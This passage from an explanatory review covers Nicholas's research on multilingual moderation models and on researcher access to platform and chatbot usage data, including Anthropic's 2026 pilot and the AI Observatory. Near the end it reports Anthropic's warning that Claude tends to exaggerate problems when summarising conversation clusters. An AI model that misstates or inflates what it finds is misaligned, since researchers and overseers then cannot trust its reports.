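The larger models did much better than the small one in nine languages but only slightly better in Arabic and Hindi, although PolyGuard had been trained on both. The large Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful statements in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. The amount of available text can't fully explain this, since Nicholas and Bhatia classify Arabic as high-resource and Hindi as medium-resource. The Hindi statements were in Latin letters, which is how many people type the language online, so a model trained on Hindi in its usual script may not recognise them. Arabic's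 many dialects may also matter, though the test did not examine this.

The guard models also flagged between 20% and 69% of the harmless statements, depending on the model and language. The choice of models may explain this more than the languages do, since developers built these models to check requests to chatbots. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a model trained mainly on English hate speech made almost no mistakes on harmless statements in other languages, but did poorly on slurs, which differ between languages. Two of the three researchers on the Sabadin study work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, and have a commercial interest in better moderation. The researchers tested no commercial service, so their figures don't show how well the large platforms' own systems perform.

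Newer research also supports the 2023 warning about translation. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that machine translation made hateful memes harder to detect for every model tested, including the largest. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tests of multilingual safety still rely on translation. Its own test avoids translation by having AI models write examples directly in each language. AI models also supplied the correct answers, and people who spoke the languages agreed with those answers about 82% of the time. The test covers Arabic, Turkish, Korean and several other widely used languages, but none of the low-resource languages where Nicholas and Bhatia found the greatest shortage of tests.

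## Research on access to company data: from social media to AI chatbots

A lack of data repeatedly hindered Nicholas's research on moderation, because only the platforms know which posts they hide and how often their software makes mistakes. His third main subject was how outside researchers could get such data without exposing users' private information or companies' trade secrets.

*Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024), published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, draws on medicine for an answer. Nicholas wrote it with Christopher Morten and Salomé Viljoen, then law professors at Columbia and Michigan. The article opens with two failed attempts to study Facebook. In 2018, researchers at Harvard announced Social Science One, a voluntary partnership through which Facebook would share data with academics. Facebook delivered only a fraction of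 the data it had promised, and its privacy protections made some of that useless for research. Two years later, NYU's Ad Observatory tried to collect data without Facebook's consent, using a browser extension that copied political ads from the site into an NYU database. Outside auditors had checked the extension for security and privacy, but Facebook suspended the researchers' access within months, saying it had to protect people's privacy.

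### Lessons from clinical trials

Clinical trial data raises the same two concerns as social media data, because it contains patients' medical details and drug companies regard some of it as a trade secret. For a long time researchers had little access to it, until scandals and investigations led US lawmakers to require more openness, over the industry's protests.

The rules now depend on the kind of data. Summary results of clinical trials are posted publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov. Individual patients' records are more sensitive, so researchers get them through intermediaries such as the Yale Open Data Access Project. The project gives data only to qualified researchers who accept its conditions, according to *Navigating the Challenges of Publicizing Social Media Data*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article. Two federal agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the National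 Institutes of Health, organise the data, fund sharing projects and enforce the rules.

Morten and colleagues want a similar system for social media. The law would require companies to share data, and regulators would control and enforce the terms of access. Funding would come from independent, preferably public, sources. The rules would differ for summary statistics, metadata and individual records. They stress institutions because a legal right of access achieves little without an agency to make it work. They also argue that the benefits of studying secret data are unpredictable, which is a reason not to limit access to questions regulators already have in mind.

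The idea goes back to CDT's *Learning to Share* (2022), in which Nicholas and Thakur also looked at how researchers obtain electricity and environmental data. The clinical trial system is the most developed of these precedents, but only about 75 to 80% of the results that the law covers reach the public, according to The Regulatory Review.

The comparison is weakest where it depends on the regulator's power. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product, but a social network can operate in the United States without anyone's approval, so an agency would have less to threaten it with. The data also differs, because trial participants agree to take part in research and doctors record their results in a standard form. Social media users signed up to talk to their friends, their posts mention other people, and a list of their contacts can identify them even without a name. Summary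 statistics avoid most of these problems, so sharing them should be easier to adapt to social media than giving access to individual records.

### The use case information gap

In *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a CDT report from August 2024, Nicholas turns to chatbots, which are harder to observe than social media. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules and TikTok seemed to be encouraging it, journalists and researchers could see the videos, and health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something similar, only the user and the company could read the conversation. A chatbot's design also reveals little about how people use it, because the same product can write a poem, assess a job application or suggest a diagnosis.

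Nicholas calls this lack of evidence the "use case information gap". Companies let outsiders try to provoke harmful answers from their systems, a practice known as red teaming. But red teaming shows what a system could do, and policymakers also need to know how often people run into a problem. For example, parents and teachers feared that ChatGPT would cause widespread cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before.

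Better data would also help outsiders assess trade-offs in chatbot policies. After researchers found that chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions anywhere in the world. This may have prevented some misinformation, but it also made Gemini useless to people who wanted to learn about an election. Without knowing how many people asked about elections and what they asked, nobody outside Google could judge whether the policy did more good than harm.

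Even complete chat logs would not always show why someone made a request. A person who asks for an email demanding an unpaid sum may be running a scam or may just find it awkward to ask a colleague for money. The report covers only popular consumer chatbots, leaving out business services and models that people run on their own computers, where there may be no central company to keep a log.

### Donations, reports and direct access

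Nicholas compares three ways to close the gap. In a data donation, users give researchers their own chats. The company could build an API that lets users grant access with a login and withdraw it later. He thinks a well-designed API would be easiest for researchers and safest for users. But, as with the APIs in his portability research, the company could restrict it, for instance by releasing a user's prompts but not the answers. Users could also download their chat history and send it to researchers. Companies have more trouble blocking this because European and Californian law includes a right to data portability. When he wrote, ChatGPT offered such a download, but Gemini, Claude and Grok did not.

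A browser extension that copies chats from the screen needs no help from the company, but researchers have to repair it whenever the company redesigns its site. *Beyond Red Teaming*, an article from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that collecting data this way from phones is nearly impossible. All these methods also depend on volunteers, who may not resemble other users. People with embarrassing chats are presumably less likely to donate them.

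Companies can instead analyse their own logs and publish the results in transparency reports. Nicholas wants them to answer questions from outside experts and to publish the common uses they identify themselves. If a chatbot's medical advice made someone seriously ill, health officials could ask how many people use it to diagnose that disease. The company might struggle to answer, because some people asking the chatbot about the disease would just be curious after reading about the case. Such reports pose little risk to privacy, but the company chooses what goes in them. Governments had already persuaded AI companies to promise reports on safety, but by August 2024 only Microsoft had published one. Nicholas describes it as mostly marketing language and statistics without context.

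Direct access to a company's logs would give researchers the fullest picture but pose the greatest privacy risk, since most users never agreed to it. A company could instead let researchers analyse data in a secure environment without seeing the raw records. It could add random noise that hides individuals but preserves overall patterns, a method called differential privacy. It could also run the researchers' queries for them. Nicholas knew of no AI company that had publicly tried any of these methods with outside researchers, so he recommended pilots. He left open whether the methods protect users well enough.

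To support these approaches, Nicholas also recommends that social media platforms tell researchers which posts are AI-generated and let users export their chats with any chatbot built into the platform. He recommends that lawmakers encourage reports on how people use AI in areas such as health, finance and education, and that they protect both researchers who collect chats in good faith with users' permission and the companies that allow it. Facebook had justified blocking the Ad Observatory partly by citing its privacy settlement with the FTC. The FTC replied that the settlement did not require this, and accused Facebook of using it "as a pretext to advance other aims".

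None of these recommendations would force an AI company to share its logs. They are much weaker than the demand in the clinical trial article, which came out only a few months earlier and treats voluntary sharing as a failure. The most likely reason is that Nicholas doubts whether the privacy methods work, and requiring access before anyone had tested them would be risky. He notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers certain data. Whether it covers chatbots depends on whether they count as search engines and whether the law treats their chats as private conversations.

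### Privacy and trade secrets

The privacy objection is serious, because people ask chatbots for medical advice and use them for therapy and sexual pleasure. Nicholas answers it most convincingly for data donations, where users choose whether to share their chats. But a donor's consent doesn't cover other people whose words appear in the chat. Someone who wants help replying to a sister's message may paste it into the chat without her consent. Nicholas's research on portability dealt with this problem of shared data, yet here he says that donations raise few privacy concerns.

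Nicholas takes his examples of direct access from other industries, such as the sharing of data on clinical trials and electricity use. These show that companies can share sensitive records safely, but the records are mostly measurements in a standard form. Chats are free text, and their details may identify the writer even with the name removed. Nicholas accepts that chatbots might present difficulties these industries have not faced.

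Companies also fear that competitors will use their chat logs to build cheaper copies of their products. Nicholas cites Berkeley researchers who trained a model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations and, by his account, reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance for $300. The example shows that raw conversations are valuable, but users had already shared these themselves. A competitor can also collect answers by questioning the chatbot, so withholding logs from vetted researchers offers limited protection. Summary statistics would be of little use for training a model.

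Companies also worry that research will damage their reputations, but Nicholas doesn't accept this as a reason to block research. Under his proposed API, companies could check researchers' safeguards but could not demand final approval of the findings or stop researchers from showing the underlying data to peer reviewers. Neutral third parties could help decide which researchers and projects to admit.

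### Donated chats and company reports

Researchers have since collected data donations without waiting for a special API. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, donated their ChatGPT histories. Only the conversations were mandatory, but the data also included names, phone numbers and email addresses, an example of the oversharing Nicholas had warned about. The researchers will not share the data with third parties and will delete it within three years of the project's end, which protects the donors but makes the results harder to check. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on a larger collection of more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 paid volunteers in the US had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini.

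Companies have also begun to publish more about usage. OpenAI publishes regularly updated statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals, and Google has studied how people use its AI at work and outside it. These come closer to the reports Nicholas wanted than Microsoft's did in 2024. But Signals is meant mainly to inform discussion of AI's role in the economy, and he was most interested in high-risk uses. The companies still choose what to measure, and outsiders can't check the results against the logs.

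### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026 Anthropic piloted a form of the direct access that Nicholas had recommended testing, working with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Nicholas had joined the company's policy staff by then. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) credits the company's Societal Impacts team with running the pilot but names no individual employees, so it doesn't show whether he took part.

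The researchers wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on, and Claude answered them for each conversation in the sample. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic's software counted the answers or grouped similar ones into clusters with a short description, and dropped clusters with too few users. Before releasing the results, staff removed or redacted descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards. This affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study.

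To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave the clusters to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. This is good evidence that sharing summaries can be safe, but it reveals little about the risks of sharing the chats themselves.

The agreements let Anthropic review the research for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people break its rules. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed the company. That freedom meets one of Nicholas's main conditions. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, helped them word their questions, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which data they received. No neutral body took part in these decisions. Anthropic has published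 the summaries, but peer reviewers can't check the original conversations.

Not being able to read the conversations also made mistakes harder to find. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative chats. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording was at fault.

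In the Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an AI model's answers to each question with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched only 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched on every conversation in the sample. Ten conversations is a very small test, and the paper gives no comparable accuracy figure for the Claude data.

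The researchers' best-known result is that, among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved consequential work, meaning tasks that affect other people, are hard to undo or have a large impact. The other 34% of all conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37%, but Anthropic summarises the finding as "over half of Claude conversations". Readers can notice the difference because the researchers published their own paper.

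The pilot is less useful for measuring harm, which was the main purpose of Nicholas's proposal. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to exaggerate problems when describing clusters, and strongly advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Questions with fixed answers are better suited to that, though Claude still has to judge each conversation correctly. The studies also left out business customers and covered only one company's products.

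### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory is more independent because it doesn't need any company's permission. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, lead the project, which combines chats from seven existing datasets collected with users' consent. According to Guo's *MIT Technology Review* article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, it covers 85,633 turns (a prompt and its response) from 24,521 conversations. The chats came from about 5,000 people, who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

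The researchers used the collection to test how much a company's choice of method can leave out. When they applied the filter from Anthropic's reports on AI and work, it excluded 48% of the conversations, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of AI research and news. Sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the excluded conversations, against 2.4% in Anthropic's analysis. Policymakers who rely on Anthropic's reports will therefore learn little about some of the most sensitive uses. This doesn't mean that Anthropic misreported anything, since it designed the reports to answer economic questions.

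The Observatory therefore studies chats with users' consent, as Nicholas wanted, and compares companies, which Anthropic's pilot could not do. It has released labels for 145 features of the chats, such as topic and sensitive content, without redistributing the chats. But it does not give users the simple donation tools he asked companies to build, and its sample is about a tenth the size of the sample in each of the pilot's studies.

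The sample is also skewed, because some of the conversations come from people who published links to their chats and others from people who used free public services such as WildChat. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses WildChat and a collection of publicly shared chats, therefore does not estimate how many AI users discuss politics. The same problem affects the Observatory's finding that WildChat conversations grew longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025. MINT Research reports that the researchers see this as a sign of growing companionship use, but WildChat may instead have attracted different users.
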